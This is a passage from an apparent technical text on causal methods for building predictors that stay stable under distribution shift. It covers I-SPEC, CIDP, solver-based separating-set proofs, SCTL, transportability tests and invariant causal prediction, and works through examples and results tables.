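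All of this relies on knowing the graph. Aspirin use, chest pain and lung cancer are dependent on one another whatever we condition on, so a PAG learned from these three variables has a circle at both ends of every edge. In some graphs in the class, aspirin use causes lung cancer, so a change in prescribing would change how common the cancer is. With only the PAG, we can no longer certify that the formula or the empty set gives a stable predictor.

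### A formula that survives a partial graph

Subbaswamy and Saria give an example in which enough of the graph can be learned. It has three features, unrelated to those of the five-variable example. X₃ causes Y, a hidden variable affects both Y and X₁, and Y and X₁ both cause X₂. The mechanism of X₁ differs between environments. From the pooled data, FCI learns

X₁ ↔ Y ←o X₃, with X₁ → X₂ and Y → X₂,

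and an edge from the environment to X₁ only. The environment column is essential here. It is independent of Y but dependent on Y given X₁, which shows that X₁ does not cause Y. Without that column, the edge between X₁ and Y would have a circle at X₁, and nothing would be certified.

Conditioning on X₁, or on its effect X₂, would connect the environment to Y. The best certified feature set is therefore X₃ alone. But there is also an interventional distribution that uses all three features:

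P(Y | do(X₁), X₂, X₃) ∝ P(Y | X₃) · P(X₂ | Y, X₁).

As in the aspirin example, this is Bayes' rule with one factor missing, here P(X₁ | Y, X₃). The formula still uses the value of X₁, because we need it to interpret X₂ as evidence about Y. We can estimate each of the two remaining factors with any machine learning method, although estimating the distribution of a feature such as X₂ may be harder than predicting Y directly.

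In their simulation of this system, the structural equation for X₂ is X₂ = 0.2Y − X₁ + noise. Adding X₁ to X₂ removes the influence of X₁ and leaves 0.2Y plus noise, which is a weak but stable signal about Y. Subbaswamy and Saria varied the coefficient α with which the hidden variable affects X₁. They trained three linear models on 50,000 samples each from environments with α = 4 and α = 8, and tested them at 100 values between −5 and 17. The expected squared errors follow from their equations:

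| Model | α = −5 | α = 0 | α = 4 (source) | α = 8 (source) | α = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, ordinary regression | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| X₃ only | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Interventional | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Using the intervention formula halves the error of the stable model. The ordinary regression is still better than either stable model for any α between about 1.5 and 12, a range much wider than the gap between the two sources. The interventional model is the better choice only if the target's α may fall outside that range.

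### How CIDP decides whether a formula exists

For a PAG, an interventional distribution is useful only if we can compute it from the observed data with a formula that is correct for every graph in the class. I-SPEC looks for such a formula with the CIDP algorithm (Jaber et al., 2019). CIDP extends the work in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) on computing the effect of any set of variables on any set of outcomes from a PAG.

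CIDP groups variables in two ways. A *bucket* contains variables connected by edges with circles at both ends, so the edges don't determine their order. A *possible c-component* contains variables that may be linked through hidden common causes. Two variables belong to the same possible c-component if they are joined by a path on which every variable in between is a collider and no edge is visible.

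The algorithm collects Y, the features in the conditioning set and their possible ancestors, and splits them into groups that it can handle separately. It then tries to remove the mechanisms of all other variables, one bucket at a time. It can remove a bucket if no variable in the bucket has an adjacent possible effect that is outside the bucket but in the same possible c-component as that variable. This means that no variable in the bucket may both directly cause an outside variable and be confounded with it. If the algorithm cannot complete the removals, it returns failure.

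In the three-feature example, X₁ and Y share a hidden cause, but X₁ cannot cause Y. X₁ causes X₂, and the arrow between them is visible, which rules out a hidden common cause of the two. We can therefore remove the mechanism of X₁. In the five-variable example, X₁ may cause Y and may also share a hidden cause with it, so CIDP fails. Using a hypothetical intervention does not resolve the ambiguity that ruled out the feature sets.

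### What the guarantee covers

I-SPEC is sound, meaning that any predictor it returns is stable to arbitrary changes in the declared mechanisms. This assumes that the PAG is correct, that all environments share one underlying graph, and that no undeclared mechanism changes in a way that matters for the predictor. If the PAG lacks an edge because a dependence was missed, I-SPEC can return a predictor that is stable in every graph the PAG represents but not in the true graph.

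When Subbaswamy and Saria published I-SPEC, nobody had proved CIDP complete, so a failure might have meant only that a better algorithm was needed. In *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence*, Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) give a new algorithm for conditional effects and prove that it is complete. If it fails, there is at least one graph in the class for which no method can compute the interventional distribution from the observed data. A developer can then look for more contexts or background knowledge instead of a better algorithm.

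Their paper also shows that it is possible to be too cautious about circles. Suppose X and Y are not adjacent, both are adjacent to Z₁ and Z₂, these two are adjacent to each other, and all the edges have circles at both ends. In every member of the class, X and Y are independent given Z₁ and Z₂, and P(Y | Z₁, Z₂) is unaffected by interventions on X. But an earlier set of rules by Zhang could not establish this, because Z₁ and Z₂ might be colliders on the path from X through Z₁ and Z₂ to Y. Jaber and colleagues prove that we can ignore paths on which the role of a variable is undetermined. (Zhang's criterion for feature sets, the one in I-SPEC, already ignored them.)

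These completeness results are about formulas that hold for every distribution a graph can generate. Extra assumptions can yield other stable predictors. In the earlier linear example with confounding, the predictor 2X had a stable error even though P(Y | X) was unstable, and no algorithm that works from the PAG alone would find this predictor.

The 2022 result also assumes no selection bias, which is doubtful for patients in a hospital. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* removes this assumption. Its algorithm returns a formula for the effect of an intervention within the selected population, such as admitted patients, using only data from that population. It fails exactly when at least one graph with selection that the PAG represents has no such formula. A different admission policy at the target hospital would still be a problem, because the policy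 would be another mechanism that shifts.

Background knowledge can also break completeness. *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs* (2025) considers graphs with no hidden common causes in which an expert has oriented some of the edges. The obvious extension of the 2022 algorithm to such graphs can report failure even when the answer is as simple as P(Y | do(X), Z) = P(Y | Z). This error is safe, since we only miss a predictor that we could have used. For PAGs, the 2026 paper shows that its results still hold with some algorithms that add experimental data and background knowledge.

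The every-member rule can also be applied to more than one class. For graphs without hidden common causes, *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) gives conditions under which a causal effect can be computed simultaneously in several graphs that are not equivalent and may not have the same edges. Such a list can arise when independence tests have too little power to determine which edges exist. The analogous rule for prediction under shift would be to certify a feature set only if it passes in every graph on the list. This would protect against some errors in the graph but leave fewer sets to choose from.

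The opposite rule is to keep every candidate that works in *at least one* graph of the class. Kostin and colleagues build their list of candidate feature sets this way, and Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, look for interventions that might be best in at least one graph that a PAG represents. Both methods can start with some bad candidates because they get feedback that I-SPEC lacks. Kostin and colleagues have labelled cases from the target, and Park and Lee's agent can try an intervention and observe the result. Without such feedback, a bad candidate might go unnoticed until it has harmed someone.

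### The cost of the search

I-SPEC searches every subset of the features, so each additional feature doubles the work. With 18 features there are 262,144 subsets, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Subbaswamy and Saria note that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. They suggest either using greedy searches, which add or remove one feature at a time, or starting by dropping features that contribute little to the prediction.

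These shortcuts don't weaken the guarantee, since every set they consider still has to pass the same test. The only risk is missing a better predictor. If there are no hidden common causes, knowing more of the graph makes the search easier, because there is then a single largest stable set. Kostin and colleagues point out that with hidden common causes, there can be as many as 2^(d/4) stable sets that cannot be enlarged, where d is the number of features, even if we know the entire graph and the shift set. For 40 features, this is 1,024 sets.

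### The intensive care study

Subbaswamy and Saria's study of mortality used data from 16,608 patients at one large hospital and 5,621 and 2,558 at two smaller ones, for a total of 24,787. Of the 18 features, 17 were real: 12 physiological measurements, age, type of admission and three chronic conditions. The other, the time of day of lab tests, was simulated. At Hospital 1, 65% of the patients who died had morning tests, compared with 40% of the survivors. At Hospital 2 both percentages were 50%, and at Hospital 3 the percentages from Hospital 1 were swapped.

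For two patients who are otherwise alike, a morning test therefore multiplies the odds of death by about 2.8 at Hospital 1 and divides them by 2.8 at Hospital 3. A model that learns the relationship at Hospital 1 and is applied at Hospital 3 will misjudge the ratio of their odds by a factor of nearly 8.

In the learned PAG, age was the only parent of mortality. Nine other variables, including bicarbonate, admission type and lab time, had bidirected edges to mortality. Under Zhang's criterion, we cannot condition on any of these nine once we declare that it shifts. This is why the AUROCs reported earlier depended so much on the size of the shift set. I-SPEC kept 13 features with only admission type and lab time declared, and 7 with all 12 possible shifts declared.

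Subbaswamy and Saria used logistic regressions and repeated the evaluation on 100 random splits of the data. Even the protected models did not have the same AUROC at every hospital. A stable P(Y | Z) does not ensure a stable AUROC, which also depends on the mix of patients. In addition, the version with two declared shifts deliberately did not protect against changes in most of the mechanisms that may have differed between the hospitals.

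They also checked whether models trained at different hospitals would rank the same patients in the same order. The median rank correlation between a model from Hospital 1 and one from another hospital was 0.82 with all features, 0.86 with two declared shifts and 0.90 with 12. With all features, the correlation was sometimes as low as 0.34.

The study shows that developers can carry out the procedure on real records, but it is weak evidence that I-SPEC would protect a model at a new hospital. There, nobody would know in advance which shift would matter, and the hospital's data would not be available for learning the graph.

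We can check one edge against the truth, because the researchers generated lab time from mortality in the simulation. The correct edge is therefore an arrow from mortality to lab time. The learned graph has a bidirected edge, which wrongly implies that mortality does not affect lab time. The mistake did no harm, because both edges have an arrowhead at lab time, which is enough to exclude lab time from the model. If FCI had put a tail there and classified the arrow as visible, I-SPEC would have certified lab time, the feature it was supposed to guard against.

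## Proving a feature set safe from independence tests

I-SPEC needs a declared shift set because it has no data from the target. Suppose instead that a target hospital has shared its patients' measurements, but not their outcomes. We still can't test directly whether Y is independent of the environment given some features, because that requires outcomes from both environments. Magliacane and colleagues show that other independences, which we can test, sometimes imply this one.

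### The task and its assumptions

The pooled table has a context variable C₁, which is 0 in all source rows and 1 in all target rows. The table may also have other context variables, such as C₂, that vary within the source. It is complete except that Y is missing wherever C₁ = 1, and the task is to predict those values. Neither the graph nor the shift set is known.

In the dosing example, a new hospital (C₁ = 1) might send us its creatinine readings (X₁) and the next-day drug levels in patients' blood (X₃), but not the doses (Y). C₂ records which reagent the laboratory used.

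Besides the JCI assumptions and faithfulness in the pooled table, the method relies on two assumptions about the target:

- **Independences involving Y carry over.** If a conditional independence that involves Y holds among the source rows, it also holds among the target rows.
- **The target context does not act directly on Y.** The graph has no arrow from C₁ to Y.

The first assumption follows from the more familiar assumption that the source and target data are each faithful to the same graph. It is weaker because it allows the target to have extra independences. For example, an experimenter in the target may set X₁ directly, so that its usual causes no longer affect it.

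The first assumption fails if the target contains a causal link that the sources lack. Suppose the new hospital's test for drug levels uses the same reagent as its creatinine test. The reagent then directly affects the measured drug level, so given the dose, the reagent and the measured level are dependent in the target but independent in every source. We would not notice, because the doses are missing. We need the second assumption because a change in the mechanism of Y might not affect the inputs, as the variant of the five-variable example showed.

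Under these assumptions, we can use tests on the source rows to learn about the graph that covers both environments. We run tests that involve Y on the source rows alone. Other tests can use the whole table and can include C₁.

### Two kinds of bias

Let Ŷ⁰(A) be the best prediction of Y from a feature set A in the source, and Ŷ¹(A) the best prediction from the same features in the target. We can learn only the first. Its distance from the best target prediction that uses all features has two parts:

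Ŷ¹(all) − Ŷ⁰(A) = [Ŷ¹(A) − Ŷ⁰(A)] + [Ŷ¹(all) − Ŷ¹(A)].

The first bracket is the transfer bias and the second is the incomplete-information bias.

For example, let Y = X₁ + u and X₃ = Y + v, where u and v are independent noise with variances 1 and 0.25. The best source prediction from both features is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₃. In the target, X₃ reads 5 units too high. For a target patient with X₁ = 3 and X₃ = 9, we should subtract 5 from X₃ and predict 3.8, but a model trained in the source doesn't know that:

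| Features used | Prediction | Transfer bias | Incomplete-information bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₃ | 7.8 | −4.0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 3.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Over all target patients, the expected squared error is 16.2 with both features and 1 with X₁ alone.

A separating set has no transfer bias, but its expected squared error can still differ between the source and the target. The expected error is the same for patients with the same feature values, but the average also depends on how common those values are. Suppose the error variance is 1 for mild cases and 4 for severe ones. If 20% of cases are severe in the source and 80% in the target, the expected squared error rises from 1.6 to 3.4, although P(Y | A) has not changed. Magliacane and colleagues conclude that the source and target errors are equal, so that the target error can be estimated without target outcomes, but the two are not always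 equal. Since we have the target inputs, we can correct the estimate by reweighting the source patients to match the target's mix of feature values.

### Three test results that settle the matter

Magliacane and colleagues give an example with the variables C₁, C₂, X₁, Y and X₃. (They write X₂ for Y.) The assumptions allow 6,400 graphs: there are 200 acyclic ways to link the three measured variables, and 32 ways for the contexts to act on them. Suppose tests on the source rows show that

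1. C₂ and Y are dependent,
2. C₂ and Y are independent given X₁, and
3. C₂ and X₃ are independent given Y.

The first two results match the pattern in the reagent example. They imply that X₁ causes Y and that X₁ and Y have no hidden common cause.

By assumption, the target context C₁ has no direct effect on Y, but it might still influence Y through other variables. Conditioning on X₁ blocks any influence through X₁. The only other possible influence is through X₃, which would require X₃ to be a cause of Y.

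The third result rules this out. If X₃ caused Y and X₁ did not affect X₃, then Y would be a collider between X₁ and X₃, and conditioning on Y would make C₂ and X₃ dependent. If X₁ did affect X₃, then C₂ would influence X₃ through X₁, and conditioning on Y would not block that path. Either way, the third test would have shown a dependence. So X₁ separates Y from C₁, and P(Y | X₁) is the same in the target.

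Eight of the 6,400 graphs agree with all three results. They differ in whether C₁ acts on X₁, whether C₁ acts on X₃, and whether Y affects X₃. We don't need to know which of the eight is correct to use X₁, but some other feature sets are safe in only some of them:

| Features used | Graphs in which they separate Y from C₁ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 8 of 8 | Proved safe |
| X₁ and X₃ | 6 of 8 | Undecided |
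| C₂ | 4 of 8 | Undecided |
| X₃ | 0 of 8 | Proved unsafe |
| None | 0 of 8 | Proved unsafe |

We can settle the second row with the target inputs by testing on the pooled table whether X₃ and C₁ are independent given X₁. If they are, C₁ does not act on X₃, and using both features is safe. If they are dependent, C₁ does act on X₃, and using both is unsafe unless Y has no effect on X₃, in which case X₃ carries no information about Y anyway.

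Tests for invariance across the sources cannot make this distinction. P(Y | X₁, X₃) is the same at every value of C₂, so {X₁, X₃} passes, as the full feature set did in the five-variable example.

Learning only what a question requires is also attractive in other areas of causal inference. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists it as an open problem for estimating causal effects, where even local methods may learn more of the graph than necessary.

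### Leaving the reasoning to a solver

Magliacane and colleagues do not work out such cases by hand. They give the problem to a logic solver, a program that determines what follows from a set of rules:

1. Train a model on every feature set in the source and rank the sets by their error.
2. Run the independence tests.
3. Give the solver the test results and the assumptions.
4. Go down the ranking and check for each set whether it must separate Y from C₁. Use the first set for which this follows.
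5. If it follows for none of them, make no prediction.

Step 4 is a proof if the tests are error-free. Real test results often contradict one another, so the solver gives each graph a penalty for the results it violates, as in the exact search described earlier. For each feature set, it then compares the lowest penalty among graphs in which the set separates Y from C₁ with the lowest penalty among graphs in which it does not. The difference is the confidence in the separation.

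Magliacane and colleagues accept any set with positive confidence, so a set can pass even when the evidence for it is only slightly stronger than the evidence against it. If the tests are consistent, the probability of a wrong decision approaches zero as the sample grows. But this guarantee again holds for each fixed distribution separately, so at any given sample size, near-cancellations can still cause the solver to decide wrongly.

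An abstention can mean that no separating set exists, or that one exists but the tests do not establish it. Someone who has to make a prediction anyway can use an ordinary model, but its transfer bias may be large.

### Results on simulated data and mice

Magliacane and colleagues generated 200 random linear models with three measured variables, two context variables and up to two hidden common causes. A context variable serving as C₁ never acted directly on Y, so the simulations satisfied the method's most doubtful assumption. They compared the method with a random forest that used whichever features had predicted best in the source.

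With large shifts and 1,000 samples per environment, the method gave an answer in 121 of the 200 cases, and its errors in those cases were lower than the random forest's. The advantage grew with the size of the shifts. When the shifts were very small, the method did worse than the random forest because it excluded useful features to avoid a negligible transfer bias. Kostin and colleagues likewise conclude from their theory of linear models that causal knowledge helps most under large shifts. The method's accuracy was low with 100 samples per environment and much better with 1,000.

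The real data were blood measurements from 441 ordinary mice and about 10 mice for each of 13 single-gene knockouts. Magliacane and colleagues made 1,000 small datasets from them, each with three measurements and two knockouts, and hid one measurement for one of the knockouts. The method abstained in 170 cases and performed about as well as the random forest in the rest.

This is weak evidence either way. With ten mice per knockout, tests will miss many dependences, and the solver can use each missed dependence in a proof as if it were an independence. That may be why the method answered more often here (83% of cases) than in the simulations (about 60%). The assumption about direct effects is also less secure here than in experiments that measure gene expression, because a missing gene could easily affect a blood measurement without acting through the two other measurements in the dataset.

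### The limit of about seven variables

The solver could handle only about seven variables on a laptop, because the number of possible graphs grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Magliacane and colleagues expected better solvers to add only a few more. To reach dozens, they suggested adapting FCI to handle the missing outcomes.

Exact solvers still work at about this scale. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) tested a new solver-based method on graphs with five to eight variables and no hidden common causes. Even so, 32 of 400 runs reached the 300-second time limit before the solver proved its answer optimal.

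Russo and colleagues' method makes it easier to check what the solver did with contradictory tests. It finds the set of test results with the smallest total penalty for discarding them such that some graph satisfies all the others, and shows which results each discarded one conflicts with. In an example with four variables, five of 14 test results were wrong. The method discarded three of the wrong results and kept the other two, and all three arrows in the graph it returned were correct. If users believe that a discarded result is correct, they can have the solver look for the best solution that keeps it. Russo and colleagues don't apply this to prediction under shift, but a similar list would let a hospital see which test results were discarded in proving a feature set safe. Such a list would be useful because, in their experiments, a standard algorithm's graph agreed with all of the algorithm's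 own test results in only 80 of 400 runs.

### Searching only near the outcome

Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021), in *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, avoid the solver and restrict the search to the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of variables such that conditioning on it makes Y independent of all the others. Without hidden common causes, the blanket consists of the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. With hidden common causes, it contains every variable connected to Y by an edge or by a path on which all variables in between are colliders.

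Javidian and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it is enough to look for separating sets within the blanket, and that standard algorithms for finding the blanket remain correct when there are hidden common causes. Their method, SCTL, works as follows:

1. Find the blanket of Y.
2. If it contains no context variable, use the whole blanket as the feature set.
3. Otherwise, test for every subset of the blanket whether Y is independent of the contexts given that subset. Among those that pass, use the one with the lowest source error.
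4. If none passes, abstain.

For n variables and a blanket of size k, this takes on the order of n + 2ᵏ tests, compared with 2ⁿ for searching all subsets. With 40 variables and a blanket of eight, that is about 300 tests instead of about a trillion. When Javidian and colleagues ran the exhaustive method of Magliacane and colleagues on 12 variables, it crashed after 72 hours without a result.

The saving has a drawback, because SCTL tests for separation directly and cannot infer it from other independences. Javidian and colleagues acknowledge that if C₁ is constant in the source, algorithms cannot discover that it belongs to the blanket. They suggest using some labelled target cases or a method for missing data.

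In the example with C₁ and C₂, suppose C₁ and Y both affect X₃. The true blanket of Y contains X₁, X₃ and C₁, but in the source rows we can find only X₁ and X₃. Since neither is a context variable, SCTL stops at step 2 and returns both, which is the unsafe pair that the solver would have rejected. SCTL is therefore a faster solution to the original problem only if some target outcomes are available.

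Javidian and colleagues' results on real data are mixed. One dataset covered 520 people in Bangladesh, and the task was to predict diabetes in people aged 50 or over from data on younger people. A model that used four symptoms had a mean squared error of 0.29. A model that used only the two they considered stable, delayed healing and partial paralysis, had an error of 0.221. But the outcome is yes or no, so predicting a 50% risk for everyone would give an error of 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the stable model. The test also treats age as a context that does not directly affect diabetes, which is doubtful.

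The second dataset had about 400,000 DNA measurements from 334 people, with sex as the context and a diagnosis of colorectal cancer as the outcome. Javidian and colleagues first used the complete dataset to select the most important features. The table shows accuracy in percent for two versions of SCTL, which differ in how they find the blanket, and for AdaBoost, an ordinary method that combines many simple classifiers:

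| Method | 1,000 features | 10,000 features | 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 91.9 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| SCTL, grow-shrink blanket | 87.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| SCTL, IAMB blanket | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.3 |
| AdaBoost | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.9 |

SCTL scales, and with the better blanket algorithm it needed at most 80 features. But the choice of blanket algorithm changed results by eight to nine points, while SCTL had no clear advantage over AdaBoost. Selecting features on the complete dataset also let information from the target into every method's training.

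Another way to improve on the original method is to replace its independence tests with a nonparametric one, as Ma (2022) does in *Causal Domain Adaptation with Copula Entropy based Conditional Independence Test*. The search for stable features then no longer depends on linear relationships, but this change does not reduce the number of feature sets to consider.

### Comparing a trial with hospital records

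*Transportability without Graphs* also looks for safe feature sets without learning a graph, but its task is to estimate how a treatment T affects an outcome in the target population. It requires a randomized trial from the source and ordinary patient records from the target that include treatments and outcomes.

Each dataset has a possible flaw. The trial may not apply to the target population, and in the records, sicker patients may have been more likely to get the treatment. Suppose a set of covariates Z takes care of both problems, by separating Y from the shift and by blocking all confounding between treatment and outcome. Then

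P(Y | do(T), Z) in the trial = P(Y | T, Z) in the target records.

We can estimate both sides and check whether they agree. They could also agree because the two problems exactly cancel each other, so we have to assume that this doesn't happen, much as the faithfulness assumption rules out other cancellations.

The method calculates the probability that Z is valid by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that outcome probabilities are the same in the trial and the records, and the second is that the records give no information about the trial. Each starts with a probability of 50%. Suppose that, among treated patients with the same value of Z, 70 of 100 in the target records recovered. If 7 of 10 in the trial recovered, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to about 74%. If only 3 of 10 did, it falls to about 12%.

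To find a good set, the algorithm starts with no covariates and adds or removes one at a time, keeping the change that makes the trial results most probable given the records. It considers only variables in the Markov blanket of Y, since the paper proves that if a valid set exists, the blanket contains one. The algorithm abstains unless the final probability is above 50%. For discrete data, the probability approaches 100% for valid sets and 0% for all others as both samples grow.

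With limited data, the method can miss bias that affects only a small group. One experiment combined a marketing trial of about 64,000 customers with 5,000 artificially biased records, so no set of covariates was valid. When the bias affected a group that made up 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set in all 20 runs, even with 50 trial customers. When the group made up 15%, the method rejected the full set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 trial customers and 10 of 20 with 1,000. A competing test designed to find bias in small groups, run at its strictest setting, rejected the set in all 20 runs with 300 customers.

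Abstention was also unreliable in a simulation with nine covariates. When two causes of the outcome that differed between the populations were hidden, no valid set existed, so the method should always have abstained. It abstained in 2 of 20 runs with 300 trial participants, 9 of 20 with 1,000 and 5 of 20 with 2,000. In the other runs, its predictions were about as good as those of the best alternative, perhaps because the hidden variables had little influence. Where they matter more, a set that passes the 50% probability threshold could give a badly wrong estimate of the treatment's effect. A stricter threshold would reduce that risk but also reject more valid sets.

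## Searching for invariance across training environments without a graph

Because the target outcomes were missing, Magliacane and colleagues had to infer that Y is separated from the target context. Source hospitals usually have outcomes, so we can test for separation among them directly by fitting a model of Y on a set of features and checking whether the relationship is the same in every hospital. This requires neither a graph nor a declared shift set, but the result covers only the hospitals in the table.

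### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this check to find causes. Suppose the environments differ in any mechanisms except that of Y, and no hidden variable affects both Y and its direct causes. The distribution of Y given its direct causes is then the same everywhere, so the set of direct causes should pass an invariance test. Other sets may pass too. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has four steps:

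1. List every subset of the features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test at the 5% level whether Y given that subset has the same distribution in all environments.
3. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
4. Return the features that appear in every kept subset.

For the second step, Peters and colleagues offer two tests for linear models. The first fits a regression on all environments except one and checks whether its predictions for the remaining environment are worse than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.

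We don't know which of the kept sets contains exactly the direct causes. But if the true set is among them, any feature that appears in all of them must be a direct cause. ICP can therefore name a false cause only if the test rejects the true set. With S* for the direct causes and Ŝ for the output,

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test keeps S*) ≥ 95%.

Ten features require 1,024 tests, but ICP needs no correction for multiple testing because its guarantee can fail only if it wrongly rejects the true set. Wrongly accepting another set may remove features from the intersection but cannot add any. The guarantee therefore holds without faithfulness. The near-cancellations that lead FCI to draw wrong arrows can only make ICP miss causes.

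ICP does require that the environments leave the mechanism of Y unchanged. In the earlier infection example, the second hospital had sicker patients for reasons not recorded in the table. The empty set fails the invariance test, but the blood marker usually passes, so ICP, like FCI, wrongly identifies the marker as a cause of the infection.

The analyst does not need to know how the environments differ. Environments can be hospitals, years, or groups defined by any variable that precedes Y, as long as the grouping does not depend on Y or its effects. Merging two environments preserves the guarantee, but ICP may then find fewer causes. With only one environment, every set of predictors passes, including the empty set, so ICP returns the empty set.

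### Causes and good predictors

ICP's output can be a poor choice of features. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, give an example in which A and B cause Y, D causes B, and the environments shift A and D. Every set that passes the invariance test contains A and at least one of B and D, so the intersection, which ICP returns, is A alone. But shifts in D still affect Y through B, so a model that uses only A makes unstable predictions even across the source environments. In their simulations of this system, methods that aim for the intersection rarely returned invariant sets.

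For prediction, it makes more sense to keep as much stable information as possible. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run the same kind of test but choose the passing set with the lowest validation error. If there are no hidden common causes, every feature is safe except the direct effects of Y that shift and the descendants of those effects. Some safe features may be redundant, and in 2021 Niklas Pfister and colleagues introduced the term *stable blanket* for the smallest subset that carries all their information about Y. When X₁, X₂ and X₃ shift in the five-variable example, the stable blanket is {X₁, X₂, X₄}.

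*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar object for linear models, the maximum invariant set. It is an invariant set whose predictions do not change when we add the features of any other invariant set.

Even the best invariant set can leave out useful features. Gu and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells cows from camels in photographs. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of the photos from one source and 70% from another. Because the percentage varies, an invariant model does not use the background. Excluding it is sensible if the match could reverse in the target, but the background remains useful wherever it matches more than half the time. Their method compromises by penalizing each feature according to how much including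 it can make predictions vary between sources, and the user sets the strength of the penalty.

### Shifts that the sources did not contain

If the sources in the five-variable example differ only in m₁, the shift in X₁, all eight sets that contain X₁ pass, as we saw earlier. In the target, X₁, X₂ and X₃ shift by t, which gives these expected squared errors:

| Features used | Error in the sources | Error in the target |
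|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 2 + t² |
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃ | 2/3 | 2/3 + t²/9 |
| X₁, X₄ | 2/3 | 2/3 + t²/9 |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 + t²/4 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X₁, X₃, X₄ | 2/5 | 2/5 + t²/25 |
| All four | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 |

ICP returns X₁. The model trained on X₁ predicts that Y equals X₁, so its error is X₂ + U_Y. This error has mean 0 and variance 2 in the sources. In the target, X₂ is higher by t, so the expected squared error is 2 + t², which has no upper bound. ICP's guarantee holds because X₁ is a cause of Y, but X₁ alone is the worst of the eight predictors for every value of t.

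Only two of the eight sets are safe, and the subset search, which picks all four features, misses both.

The outcome depends on which mechanisms happened to differ among the sources. The next table assumes that each of the listed mechanisms shifts in a source of its own:

| Mechanisms that differ among the sources | Sets that pass | ICP returns | Target error | Best passing set | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
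| None | 16 | Nothing | 3 + 4t² | All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| X₃ | 8 | Nothing | 3 + 4t² | X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 |
| X₁ | 8 | X₁ | 2 + t² | All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| X₁, X₃ | 4 | X₁ | 2 + t² | X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 |
| X₁, X₂ | 4 | X₁, X₂ | 1 | All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 2 | X₁, X₂ | 1 | X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1 | X₁, X₂ | 1 | X₁, X₂ | 1 |

(Where ICP returns nothing, the error is that of predicting the source average for everyone.)

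ICP needs variation in X₁ and X₂ to identify them as causes. The subset search needs variation in X₃, because that is the feature it must learn to exclude. In the last row, the search rejects X₄ because it shifted among the sources, even though it does not shift in the target.

Invariance tests do not require users to know which mechanisms varied among the sources, so users may not know which shifts their guarantee covers. ICP returns X₁ in both the third and the fourth row, so we cannot tell from its output whether X₃ ever varied. Before relying on a set that passed, we should check whether each mechanism that might change in the target also changed in at least one source.

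### Minimal invariant sets

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, works out exactly which sets pass when there are no hidden variables and the environments are varied enough. The environments have to meet two conditions:

- Any set that contains a descendant of Y gives a different distribution of Y in at least two environments.
- So does any set that lacks one of the direct causes.

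The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its descendants. There are usually several, because adding a feature that Y does not affect leaves the predictions unchanged. The direct causes form the only *minimal* invariant set, meaning one that contains no smaller invariant set.

When both conditions hold, as in the last row of the table above, no invariant set predicts better than the direct causes. This is ideal for finding causes, but prediction may be better if the first condition fails, provided that the effects of Y that never shifted among the sources do not shift in the target either.

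If the second condition fails, there may be more than one minimal set. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2024) gives the example of a chain in which the environment changes A, A causes B, and B causes Y. Conditioning on either A or B blocks the path from the environment to Y, so both {A} and {B} pass. The two sets share no feature, so ICP returns nothing.

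One solution is to take the union of the minimal invariant sets, which here contains A and B. Mogensen and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as invariant ancestry search. It finds ancestors of Y, which need not be direct causes. Nguyen and Sabuncu instead choose the minimal set with the lowest prediction error, which is {B}. They prove that this gives all the direct causes if the tests are correct, there are no hidden common causes, and the environment influences every direct cause, directly or indirectly. A single change far upstream can therefore be enough, whereas ICP may need a change in every feature's mechanism.

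A minimal invariant set is no safer in the target than a larger one. When the sources differ only in X₁, the minimal invariant set is {X₁}, and its error is 2 + t².

### When some causes are hidden

A hidden variable does little harm if it only lies between a measured cause and Y. Suppose a drug affects survival through its level in the blood, which nobody measured. Borriero and colleagues prove that Y has an invariant distribution given its measured direct causes and the measured causes of its hidden ones. The search can therefore return an ancestor, such as the dose, in place of the missing direct cause. The invariance fails if the environments act directly on the hidden variable, for example if one hospital uses a tablet that the body absorbs faster.

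On simulated data with eight features, three hidden variables and two outcomes, choosing the passing set that best balanced fit and size recovered the correct structure in 92% of 50 runs.

A bigger problem arises when Y and one of its direct causes share a hidden common cause. Then only the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise stay the same in every environment, which Borriero and colleagues call weak invariance. The distribution of Y given its direct causes can change, as in the earlier example with Y = 2X + u, where the ordinary invariance test would reject every feature set.

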